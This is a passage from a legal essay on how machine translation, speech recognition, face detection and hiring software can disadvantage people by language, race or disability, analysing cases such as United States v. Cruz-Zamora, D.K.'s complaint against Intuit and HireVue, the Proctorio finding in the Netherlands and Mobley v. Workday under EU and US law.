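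The figures don't isolate the effect of language either. Speakers of Mam, another Mayan language, lost only 50 per cent of their cases. Many of them live near Oakland, and the San Francisco court that hears their cases refused 19 per cent of all applicants in 2023. The court's location clearly matters a great deal, and an applicant's country of origin or access to a lawyer may matter too. The figures are a good reason to investigate, and a court might accept them as part of a case, but they would not prove that a particular mistranslation was discriminatory.

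### Where European law protects language

Neither EU law nor the European Convention on Human Rights binds the Israeli police or American immigration judges. Suppose instead that police in Lyon arrest a Tunisian baker over the same mistranslated greeting, and that the French asylum office rejects an Afghan woman's claim because its translation tool changed "I" to "we" in her Pashto statement.

Article 14 of the Convention prohibits discrimination on grounds that expressly include language. It applies only in connection with another Convention right. The baker could rely on the right to liberty in Article 5, and the Afghan woman could rely on Article 3, which forbids states from sending people to countries where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. Neither would have to prove that language is a proxy for ethnic origin. The state could still defend a difference in treatment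 by showing that it served a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

The European Court of Human Rights has also held, in *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), that a state can discriminate by treating people the same when their situations differ significantly. This helps the Afghan woman, because the office judged her by the same standard of consistency as someone who writes in French, although only her words had gone through software. *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024), about an identity check on a Black man at Zurich's main station, would help the baker more. The court found that the circumstances raised a presumption of discrimination, which the Swiss government failed to rebut. If the baker had evidence that Lyon's police verify translations from other languages, he could ask a court to presume discrimination in his case. No judgment seems to have applied Article 14 to machine translation.

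Article 21 of the EU Charter also prohibits discrimination based on language. It probably helps the Afghan woman, because France is implementing EU law when it handles asylum claims. To rely on it, the baker would first have to find an EU rule that governs his arrest, which is difficult if the police acted under ordinary French criminal law.

The EU's equality directives don't list language as a protected ground. American law has long linked language to national origin, but a claimant under the EU's race directive must show a link to ethnic origin, and the EU's Court of Justice has made that difficult.

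### How Jyske Finans limits the link to ethnic origin

Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, moved to Denmark in 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. When he and his partner borrowed money for a used car, the lender, Jyske Finans, saw his birthplace on his driving licence and demanded a copy of his passport or residence permit. It asked nothing more of his partner, who was born in Denmark. The Danish Equal Treatment Board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination. The lender went to court, arguing that it was following rules against money laundering.

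In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled out direct discrimination because a birthplace is at most one sign of ethnic origin and can't establish it alone. The Court added that nobody can assume each country has only one ethnic group.

The Court also rejected the claim of indirect discrimination. Huskic's side argued that the rule favoured ethnic Danes, whatever his own ethnic origin. The Court replied that the rule treated everyone born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association alike. A practice is indirect discrimination only if it puts people of a *particular* ethnic origin at a disadvantage, so a general statement that it affects some ethnic groups more than others is not enough.

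A claim based on language is somewhat stronger than one based on birthplace, because the Court names language among the marks of an ethnic group, but language still isn't enough by itself. The judgment also suggests that a claimant should describe the disadvantaged group narrowly. A complaint that a tool works badly for people who don't speak a major European language closely resembles the one that failed in *Jyske Finans*. A claimant who says the tool works badly in Pashto, and that this puts Pashtuns at a disadvantage, has identified an ethnic group but needs evidence about Pashto specifically. For the baker, "Arabic speakers" would be too broad, since many ethnic groups speak Arabic. He might have to show that the tool fails in a particular dialect and that the dialect, together with culture and background, marks his group.

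The December 2025 judgment on Danish public housing may make this easier. The Court accepted that a law using the category "immigrants from non-Western countries" might discriminate on grounds of ethnic origin, even though these immigrants don't form one ethnic group. It left the final assessment to the Danish judges. EU Law Analysis (2026) notes that the Court didn't fully adopt the opinion of its Advocate General, who considered the distinction ethnic and the discrimination direct. A claimant could argue that a tool that fails in many non-Western languages affects a similarly mixed group, but a law that explicitly classifies people by origin is much stronger evidence of discrimination than software that works worse in some languages.

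Even a convincing link to ethnic origin wouldn't bring these two cases within the race directive. An arrest doesn't fit easily into any of the areas the directive covers. The directive also doesn't affect states' rules on the entry and residence of non-EU citizens, which probably excludes the asylum decision. The Afghan woman could use the directive more easily once France had let her stay, for instance if a landlord or job centre used a tool that garbled her messages. In an asylum case, she has to rely on the Charter and the Convention. *Jyske Finans* matters less there because both list language as a protected ground.

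### Consent through Google Translate

The clearest ruling on police use of machine translation did not concern discrimination. On 21 September 2017, a Kansas trooper, Ryan Wolting, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke Spanish and very little English, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. Wolting gave him a warning, then asked more questions and searched the car. He found about 14 pounds (6 kilograms) of methamphetamine and cocaine.

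American police normally need a warrant or the person's consent to search. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), prosecutors said Cruz-Zamora had consented. The US District Court for the District of Kansas held that they had to prove the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and that they had failed to do so.

Wolting testified that he had typed "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?". Google Translate turned the first version into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* and translated that back into English as "Can I find the car". *Buscar* means to look for something, whereas a request to search a car would normally use *registrar*. Two professional interpreters testified that a Spanish speaker would have had to guess what the trooper meant. One counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand. The patrol car's camera recorded him saying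 "Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes", but nobody kept a record of the question on the screen, so the judge couldn't tell what he had agreed to.

As a fallback, the prosecutors invoked the good-faith exception, which lets a court admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer made a reasonable mistake, usually by relying on somebody else's error. They argued that the error was Google's, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish couldn't have checked a human interpreter's work either. A federal court in Texas had accepted much the same argument a year earlier, in *Salas Antuna*. But the driver in that case had opened the trunk after the officer also asked in English and pointed at it, so he had apparently understood. The Kansas judge thought an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or destination, but not to obtain consent to a search, especially when he had more reliable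 options. The judge excluded the drugs from evidence.

The prosecutors had to prove that Cruz-Zamora understood the question, so gaps in the evidence counted against them. He didn't have to show that Google Translate was worse in Spanish than in other languages, or that Wolting treated Latino drivers differently. In a discrimination claim, he would have had to supply much of the missing evidence himself.

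The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and excluding evidence helps only people whom the state prosecutes, so a driver with nothing in the car would get no benefit. The judge also relied on testimony that Google Translate couldn't take context into account, which is much less true of current models. A court might therefore trust a newer tool more, but a missing record would still have to be supplied some other way, such as by a body camera that stores every translated question with its answer.

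The baker in Lyon also has a claim that doesn't depend on discrimination. Article 5 of the Convention allows police to arrest a suspect only on reasonable suspicion, based on facts that would satisfy an objective observer. He could argue that an unchecked machine translation of one word isn't enough, particularly when a colleague could have read the original. If a court agreed, he would have a right to compensation. The police might answer that a possible attack left no time to check, but they had found only a photo of a bulldozer and no weapons, which makes that answer less convincing.

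### Checking translations in asylum cases

EU asylum law gives applicants an interpreter for the interview if they need one, and a chance to correct translation errors in the record. These rules would help the Afghan woman only if she learned of the error in time. She can't spot a wrong French pronoun, so somebody has to read the statement back to her in Pashto. If the office translates her letter internally and never shows her the result, the chance to correct the interview record doesn't help her.

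A British tribunal dealt with this kind of check in October 2026, in an asylum appeal that Lee (2026) describes in *AA v SOSHD*. A witness had written a letter saying that the applicant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that Egypt has banned. The letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format". The judge recognised this as chatbot text and questioned the witness, who said he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge criticised the applicant's solicitors for failing to notice the leftover sentence. Nobody argued that the machine translation itself weakened the evidence, given that a person had been involved.

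The tribunal therefore didn't decide how much weight an unchecked translation deserves, but the case shows why the original text matters. The witness was present, the Arabic original existed, and someone who knew both languages had compared it with the translation. The same check would have revealed the error in the Afghan woman's file, but nobody did it before the judge rejected her claim.

Secrecy makes such checks harder. According to Open Rights Group, a legal opinion it commissioned in March 2026 found that the Home Office may be breaking data protection law if applicants can't correct inaccurate summaries. The argument applies at least as well to translations, since a wrong pronoun attributed to an applicant is inaccurate information about her. An authority could avoid the problem by telling applicants when it has used a tool, keeping the original, and having a human translator check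 any passage it intends to hold against them.

### The AI Act's "preparatory task"

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists uses that are normally high-risk, including helping authorities examine asylum applications and some police uses, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence. Developers of these systems must, among other things, use suitable training data, keep logs, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and allow for human oversight.

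A translation tool built for an asylum office seems to fall within the Act's list of high-risk uses, because it helps officials examine applications. It's less clear whether a police translation tool does. Translating a social media post isn't a listed use in itself, but it may become part of one if officers use the tool to assess evidence. Classification also depends on the purpose the developer intends for the system. Facebook didn't design its translate button for police work, so an officer's use of the button wouldn't by itself make it high-risk.

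Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform only a preparatory task. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example, on the grounds that such a system's output has very little effect on the assessment that follows. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not themselves binding.

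That reason holds for some documents. An asylum office may use machine translation to find out which department should deal with a covering letter, or to skim a hundred pages before choosing which ones to send to a human translator. Someone will probably notice a mistake in these translations before it harms anyone.

Calling the translation preparatory doesn't fit either case here. In the Afghan case, the written statement may well have been an initial document, but the judge's later assessment relied partly on comparing it with the interviews, and the tool had changed the statement. In the Israeli case, the translation came first, but by Haaretz's account no Arabic speaker looked at the original before the arrest. A translation is hardly preparatory when the only later step is to act on it. A more useful test would be whether someone who can read the original will check it before making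 a decision that depends on the translation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) could lead to similar results. They call for a narrow reading of the exemptions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, says a system can't use the exemption if it belongs to a larger AI system whose combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. If police software collected posts, translated them and flagged dangerous people, its developer could hardly argue that the translation tool was just a harmless preliminary step. Freshfields notes that components can stay outside the high-risk class only if they are genuinely separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

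The guidelines are less helpful when an official reads a translation and makes the decision alone, because no larger AI system is involved. An asylum office's supplier could still point to recital 53. Developers also make the first assessment of whether a tool is exempt, and a developer that sells the tool has an interest in finding that it is. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, but even these will not bind courts.

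The high-risk rules are not yet in force because lawmakers postponed them in 2026. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including policing and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An asylum office that starts using a translation tool before December 2027 must still respect the Charter, the Convention and the rules on fair procedure, but the Act will not yet require the developer to keep logs or show how well the tool handles Pashto.

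## Speech recognition that fails some job applicants

Speech recognition software turns spoken words into text in the same language. Like a translation model, it learns from examples, and it tends to make more mistakes with voices that were rare in those examples. Some employers use it in recorded video interviews, where a program can transcribe an applicant's answers and score the transcript before a manager sees it. An applicant can then be rejected because of errors in the transcript.

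In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, filed a complaint about such an interview with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). It accuses two companies of discriminating against a Deaf Indigenous woman, whom it calls D.K. One is Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, and the other is HireVue, which supplied the interview platform. (The capital letter in "Deaf" means that she identifies with Deaf culture.)

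### D.K.'s interview

According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. is a Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. In late 2019 she began answering tax questions for Intuit's TurboTax customers. They rated her highly, but in her first year she scored low on how closely she followed her call scripts. Intuit measured this with software, which missed some of her words and so recorded departures from the script that she hadn't made. Her supervisors told her nothing could be done about the measure, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chats. In 2021 it promoted her to a post supporting a team of about 400, where she earned a bonus every year.

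In 2023 D.K. warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue might exclude disabled applicants. In spring 2024 she applied for a seasonal manager job, and in June Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview, in which a recorded speaker asks questions and the applicant records timed answers. She asked for a trained human captioner to type the speaker's words in real time. Intuit replied that HireVue had subtitles she could turn on. She couldn't find that option, so she used Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words.

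Intuit rejected her on 13 August. In September she received an email advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". D.K. called that advice "deeply offensive" in *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace* (2025).

The captions affected how well D.K. could understand the questions. Human captioning would have solved that problem, but it would not have changed how accurately the software processed her answers if it transcribed them automatically.

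### What the companies say

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was based on an "inaccurate assumption", because Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations meritless and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, most of the claim about speech recognition fails. D.K. has little direct evidence to contradict him. She inferred from the sender's address and the generic wording that HireVue's software had written the feedback. The email's advice to practise explaining tax concepts is odd, since most of the interview questions were about managing staff, but a person could have sent a standard text. Friedman's statement doesn't address the missing subtitles.

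*Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, listed both agencies' investigations as pending. No finding, settlement or lawsuit seems to have followed, but the EEOC keeps its investigations confidential and could have closed this one without announcing it.

### How much accuracy varies between speakers

Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. If an applicant says "I would ask why she was late" and the transcript reads "I would ask white she late", the software has changed one word and dropped another, making two errors in seven words, or 29 per cent.

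Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The average error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. The systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20 per cent of the clips of Black speakers, but in fewer than 2 per cent of the clips of white speakers. These systems are now out of date, but the study shows that an average error rate can understate how many people's answers become unusable.

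More recent figures show gaps for foreign accents too. Sheard (2025), in *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, cites a hiring software company's own error rates, which were below 10 per cent for native English speakers in the United States and 12 to 22 per cent for non-native speakers, depending on their country.

The gap is far wider for Deaf speech. In a study that appeared in print in January 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 24 deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and nine hearing speakers. The average error rate was 53 per cent for the deaf and hard-of-hearing group and 5 per cent for the hearing group. But the rate was only about 10 per cent for deaf speakers whom human listeners found easy to understand. The group average is therefore weak evidence about D.K., whom customers evidently understood on the phone. Her old call recordings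 would be better evidence, because they would show how often software misheard her.

For Indigenous speakers, the ACLU relies on *Uneven success*, a 2022 study of ethnic dialects by Wassink and colleagues. None of these studies measured HireVue's system on Pawnee speakers. Systems on sale in late 2026 probably make fewer errors than those tested, but a court would need to know about the version Intuit used in June 2024, if it used one.

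The problem extends beyond one supplier. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, another company that sells hiring tests. The complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence, but it also covers the risk that AI video interviews work worse for disabled applicants and people with accents.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, covers race but not disability. D.K.'s lawyers argue that HireVue's technology has a disparate impact on the basis of race. To show this, they would have to link the technology's speech recognition errors to racial differences in hiring results.

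The usual starting point is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the EEOC's 1978 guidelines. It compares each group's pass rate with the highest group's rate. A rate below 80 per cent of the highest generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Three invented employers illustrate how the rule works and where it misleads.

| Employer | White applicants who passed | Indigenous applicants who passed | Ratio of pass rates | Gap in standard deviations |
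|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 of 400 (60%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| B | 240 of 400 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| C | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) | 1,080 of 2,000 (54%) | 0.90 | 5.0 |

The last column shows the size of the gap relative to the variation expected from chance alone. Courts often look for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations.

Employer A fails the four-fifths rule, and its gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Employer B has a lower ratio, but the rates would have been equal if two more Indigenous applicants had passed. Employer C satisfies the rule, although its gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Courts therefore don't treat the rule as decisive. A worker could still present the same arithmetic if the EEOC withdrew its guidelines.

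D.K.'s situation probably resembles employer B's. Few Indigenous people are likely to apply for one company's seasonal manager jobs, and very few of them will also be deaf. Her lawyers believe the people Intuit chose were not deaf or Indigenous, but they give no pass rates. They could try to combine results from all the Intuit jobs that used HireVue interviews, if the company had to hand over the data.

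Studies of word errors can explain a gap in pass rates, but they can't show that one exists. A dropped "was" might not change the score from a program that looks for an answer's main ideas, but it might lower the score from one that rewards fluent sentences. Title VII lets a worker challenge the whole hiring process if its parts can't be separated for analysis, so D.K. might not have to separate the effect of the transcription from the effect of the scoring.

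### Business necessity and alternatives

If D.K. proved a disparity, Intuit would have to show that the interview was "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Managers need to communicate, so testing communication is reasonable. But a score that drops because software misheard an answer is a poor measure of how well the applicant communicates with people. Intuit could present a study showing that applicants with higher scores later did better at work. Such a study would be less convincing if it included hardly any Indigenous employees.

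Even if Intuit succeeded, D.K. could win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that met the company's needs but that it refused to adopt. Managers could watch the recordings themselves, or a person could correct the transcripts before the software scored them. The complaint doesn't say that D.K. proposed either. Her 2023 warning would help show that Intuit knew about the problem, but she may also need to show that it knew of a workable solution.

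### Why workers can still sue

The EEOC is unlikely to make this argument for her. HR Dive reported that it removed its guidance on AI and workplace discrimination from its website in 2025. In April of that year, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies, as far as the law allowed, to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. Even before the order, the commission had not brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The commission reportedly closed its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025, and these may have included the race part of D.K.'s complaint.

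However, the EEOC can't stop a worker from suing. Title VII requires her to file a charge with the commission first, and in Colorado she has 300 days to do so. D.K. filed 218 days after her rejection. If the commission dismisses a charge, or hasn't resolved it within 180 days, the worker can get a notice of her right to sue and then has 90 days to go to court. Disparate impact is written into Title VII, so agencies can't repeal it as they did their Title VI regulations. The Justice Department's opinion on the EEOC's guidelines also doesn't bind judges.

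An employer could still ask a judge to adopt the government's constitutional argument. The Justice Department is already making a similar argument against a new Colorado law on AI, saying that requiring AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. D.K. relies on an older state law, the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, but a broad ruling against the new law could weaken her claim too.

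If a disparate-impact claim succeeds, a court can order back pay or a change in the hiring process, but it can't award damages for distress unless the discrimination was intentional.

### What reasonable accommodation requires

D.K.'s disability claim is probably stronger. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires an employer to make reasonable accommodations for the known limitations of a qualified applicant, unless they would cause "undue hardship". An accommodation is a change that gives the person a fair chance, such as a sign language interpreter or extra time. The employer owes this duty to each individual, so it doesn't matter whether other deaf applicants passed the interview.

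The federal government also still enforces this duty. In *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter*, Romero (2026) reports on a case the commission is pursuing over a single applicant.

D.K. was apparently qualified for the manager's job, since she had the required experience and Intuit had advanced her to the interview stage. She had also told the company what she needed. The dispute is therefore probably about whether Intuit offered an adequate substitute. An employer may choose between effective accommodations, so working subtitles might have been enough.

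D.K.'s lawyers have described the subtitles in slightly different ways. The ACLU writes in one place that parts of the audio had no subtitles and in another that there was no option to turn them on. *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a page by Public Justice, which also represents her, says that many questions lacked them. The subtitles were inadequate in every version, but Intuit would use the differences to question her account. It might also point out that D.K. felt confident during the interview that she knew the answers. She could reply that she was answering the questions as Chrome had transcribed them.

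Intuit could hardly claim that providing human captioning would have been an undue hardship. The assessment took about three hours, so captioning would have cost about $600 at an assumed $200 an hour, and Intuit has more than 18,000 employees.

D.K. might not have to prove that better captions would have got her the job. In *Exby-Stolley v. Board of County Commissioners* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers Colorado held that a worker can bring a failure-to-accommodate claim without showing a separate harmful decision, such as a dismissal or demotion. Her accommodation claim could succeed even if Friedman is right that no AI assessed her answers. But she would probably recover much less money if she couldn't link the captions to her rejection.

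The ADA has separate rules for tests. An employer may not use selection criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability" unless they are job-related and necessary. A test must also measure the applicant's skills and not her impaired hearing or speech, unless it is meant to measure hearing or speaking. Intuit could argue that a manager needs to speak clearly. But the job depends on colleagues and customers understanding her, and five tax seasons of good reviews are better evidence that they do than a transcript is.

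If D.K. had applied for the same job in Europe, the Framework Directive would have given her a similar right to reasonable accommodation.

### The Dutch exam software

D.K. doesn't need statistics for her disability claim, but many people whom a tool fails can only claim that it disadvantages a group they belong to. The case of Robin Pocornie, the Dutch student who complained about face recognition in online exams, shows how much such a person can prove without access to the software. She took the exams at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020 and 2021, when the university used Proctorio to prevent cheating. The program checked through her webcam that someone was present. It often displayed "face not found" or "room too dark", and she sometimes had to log in again during an exam.

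In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued its interim finding, a presumption of discrimination based partly on general research about face detection. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), which reprints the institute's statement, explains that Pocornie could rely on such research because she had no effective way to examine Proctorio herself. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed this approach in similar cases. Both sides also agreed that the software had caused her some trouble.

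The university's first defence was weak. It passed on Proctorio's denial and referred to an outside study that nobody could read. It also provided login data that didn't properly compare Pocornie with other students. The institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

In October 2023 the institute decided that the software had not discriminated against her. The university had shown that she had no more problems than other students and that her problems had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023). The institute added that Proctorio or similar software might still lead to discrimination in other situations.

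Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the institute didn't blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, accepting that it had been under pressure during the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's own information. But the institute found racial discrimination in how the university handled her complaint, which it had left for seven months. The institute's decisions aren't legally binding, but VU Amsterdam apologised to her.

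The university's new evidence included a statistical report by one of its own professors. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom analysed the report and argued that it didn't prove the software was free of discrimination (*Monthly update on human rights & tech*, 2023). The group also criticises the institute for looking only at Pocornie's case instead of examining how the software works in general. Jansen Reventlow (2023), in *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, adds that the broadcaster RTL Nieuws had recently tested Proctorio and found that it failed to recognise Black faces properly.

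The institute had a good reason to look at the individual case, since a tool that works worse for dark-skinned people on average can still fail one of them because of a bad connection. But login data may not show a real disadvantage. Pocornie took exams with a lamp shining in her face so that the software would detect her. If the lamp worked, her record would look ordinary because she was compensating for the fault. Similarly, D.K.'s overall scores at Intuit stayed high partly because the company had taken her off the phone, so they don't show that its speech software worked for her.

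In an American disparate-impact case, Pocornie's evidence would probably not have required the university to respond. General research and a few bad experiences don't establish a disparity in the results of a particular employer or school. Under European law, the same evidence created a presumption of discrimination, but she still lost once the university produced data about her own exams.

A job applicant may be able to get better evidence than Pocornie had, because a video interview leaves a recording. Someone could transcribe it by hand, count the software's errors and run the corrected transcript through the same scoring program. If the score went up, the transcription errors had lowered it. An employer could run the same test with volunteers who have different accents before using the tool on applicants.

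The records are hard to get. In Europe, an applicant could ask for the recording and transcript under the GDPR, which gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. D.K. asked Intuit for her personnel file under Colorado law in October 2024, but the company had sent her very little of it by the time of the complaint. In a lawsuit she could demand the recording, any transcript and any score, which should show whether software assessed her answers.

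## Who is liable: developer, deployer or platform

D.K.'s complaint names the employer and the company that supplied the interview platform. A faulty translation can involve a third company. Suppose a Palestinian electrician applies in Arabic for a job at a shipyard in Hamburg. She writes that she comes from a Palestinian family, but the shipyard's recruitment program translates this into German as "I come from a family of Palestinian terrorists", and the shipyard rejects her.

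| Party | Part in the translation |
|---|---|
| Developer | Trained a general language model and sells access to it |
| Software company | Built the model into a recruitment program |
| Shipyard (deployer) | Used the program to read applications |
| Electrician | Wrote the Arabic letter and never saw the German version |

Even if a court agrees that the rejection was discrimination based on ethnic origin, she still has to find a company that owes her compensation. Gerards and Xenidis count this among the main challenges algorithms pose for equality law, because so many parties design, sell and use them.

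### Why the deployer usually has to pay

EU discrimination law mostly regulates relationships, such as those between an employer and an applicant or a shop and a customer. The shipyard is the obvious defendant because it was hiring. The other two companies didn't offer the electrician a job or sell her anything.

Under EU law, she doesn't have to prove fault. In *Dekker*, the pregnancy case, the Court of Justice also held that an employer that breaks the ban on discrimination is fully liable even without fault. It confirmed this in *Draehmpaehl* (1997), ruling that Germany could not make compensation depend on the employer's fault for a man who had answered a job advertisement for an *Assistentin* (female assistant). The shipyard therefore can't escape liability by showing that it bought a reputable program and had no reason to distrust it. Many scholars consider the AGG's fault condition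 for lost earnings incompatible with *Draehmpaehl*.

Blaming the software doesn't help the deployer either. In *Recruiter of computer?*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) tells employers that they are responsible if a recruitment algorithm discriminates, even by accident. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law has expressly barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October. This approach is sound because the deployer decides whether to use a tool, for which decisions, and whether anyone checks the result, and because employers could otherwise avoid discrimination law by buying software.

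However, the shipyard can't retrain the model or see why it failed. The developer can, but German employment law gives the electrician no direct claim against the developer. In 2014 the Bundesarbeitsgericht dismissed a rejected applicant's claim against a recruitment agency, because only the employer owes compensation under section 15 of the AGG. If a recruitment agency isn't liable under that section, a software supplier almost certainly isn't either.

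### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit has gone furthest in testing whether a supplier can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and none of them hired him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

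Federal employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the plaintiff argued that Workday was an agent of the companies that had handed it part of their hiring. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let this argument go forward. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating a task to software and delegating it to a person.

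At the hearing, the judge asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they have no intent to discriminate. If the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for the intentional discrimination. She thought Congress had closed this gap by including agents in the definition of "employer".

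Mobley lost on other points because he had not adequately alleged that Workday finds workers for employers, which would make it an employment agency, or that it intended to discriminate. His disparate impact claims survived, but the judge decided only that his allegations would be enough if he proved them.

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally approved a nationwide group action against Workday for age discrimination, which applicants can choose to join. According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts share that view, but Judge Lin disagreed. She also kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters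 in the state, as Law360 reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to reject further group claims about race, sex, age and disability. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If this is right, it weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections, but it doesn't affect the argument that a vendor can be an agent. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

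### Whether a translation tool can be an agent

Chang argues that the agency theory should survive the federal government's retreat from disparate impact, because it rests on the word "agent" in the statute and not on a government agency's guidance. He would decide whether a vendor is an agent by how much of the decision the employer has handed over. A vendor whose software rejects people before anyone reads their files would be an agent, but one that only supplies a searchable database would not. A vendor whose software makes recommendations would be an agent if recruiters almost always follow them. Judge Lin similarly reasoned that a spreadsheet's maker would not become an employer's agent just because the employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty.

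If the shipyard were in California, the supplier of its recruitment program could argue that translation is more like the spreadsheet, since the program doesn't choose whom to interview. That is probably right if the program only translates. But if it also scored the translated letters and hid the low-scoring ones from the recruiter, the supplier would look much more like Workday.

The developer is further from the decision. Chang excludes those who publish a model for others to download and run, because they have no agreement to act for the employer. The developer in the example does have a contract, but it is with the software company, and the developer may never have heard of the shipyard.

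Chang contrasts Mobley's case with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in Georgia in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and recognised within ninety minutes that the answer was false, so in Chang's view the decision remained with the user. This comparison is less helpful to the maker of a translation tool, because a recruiter who can't read Arabic may never recognise the error.

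California law offers a somewhat better chance of holding a company other than the employer liable. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that companies acting as an employer's agents can be directly liable for discrimination. Since October 2025, the state's rules have defined an agent as anyone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" on its behalf, including through an automated decision system. Reading job applications is arguably such a function.

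In January 2026, some applicants avoided the question of agency by suing Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, under consumer reporting laws, which were written for businesses such as credit bureaus. Those laws give people the right to see and dispute what a report contains. If a court accepted that a translated application is a consumer report, they would help an applicant harmed by a translation she never saw.

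### Meta's delivery of job advertisements

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights made the clearest European finding against a technology company for its own algorithm, which Facebook uses to choose who sees a job advertisement. Between 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook in several countries. Men made up 90.9 per cent of the audience for advertisements for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6 per cent for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

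Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights foundation, Bureau Clara Wichmann, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook in Europe. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented them, the institute treated the display of job advertisements as a service under Dutch equality law. Tests of how Facebook displayed these advertisements raised a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Because the algorithm learns from users' clicks, it could reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitored it. The institute held that Meta had a duty to check for this and correct it.

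Meta had told journalists that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. This did not address the complaint, because the skew arose after the advertisers had made their choices. For the same reason, the employers were weak defendants, since a garage that places a neutral advertisement doesn't decide which Facebook users see it.

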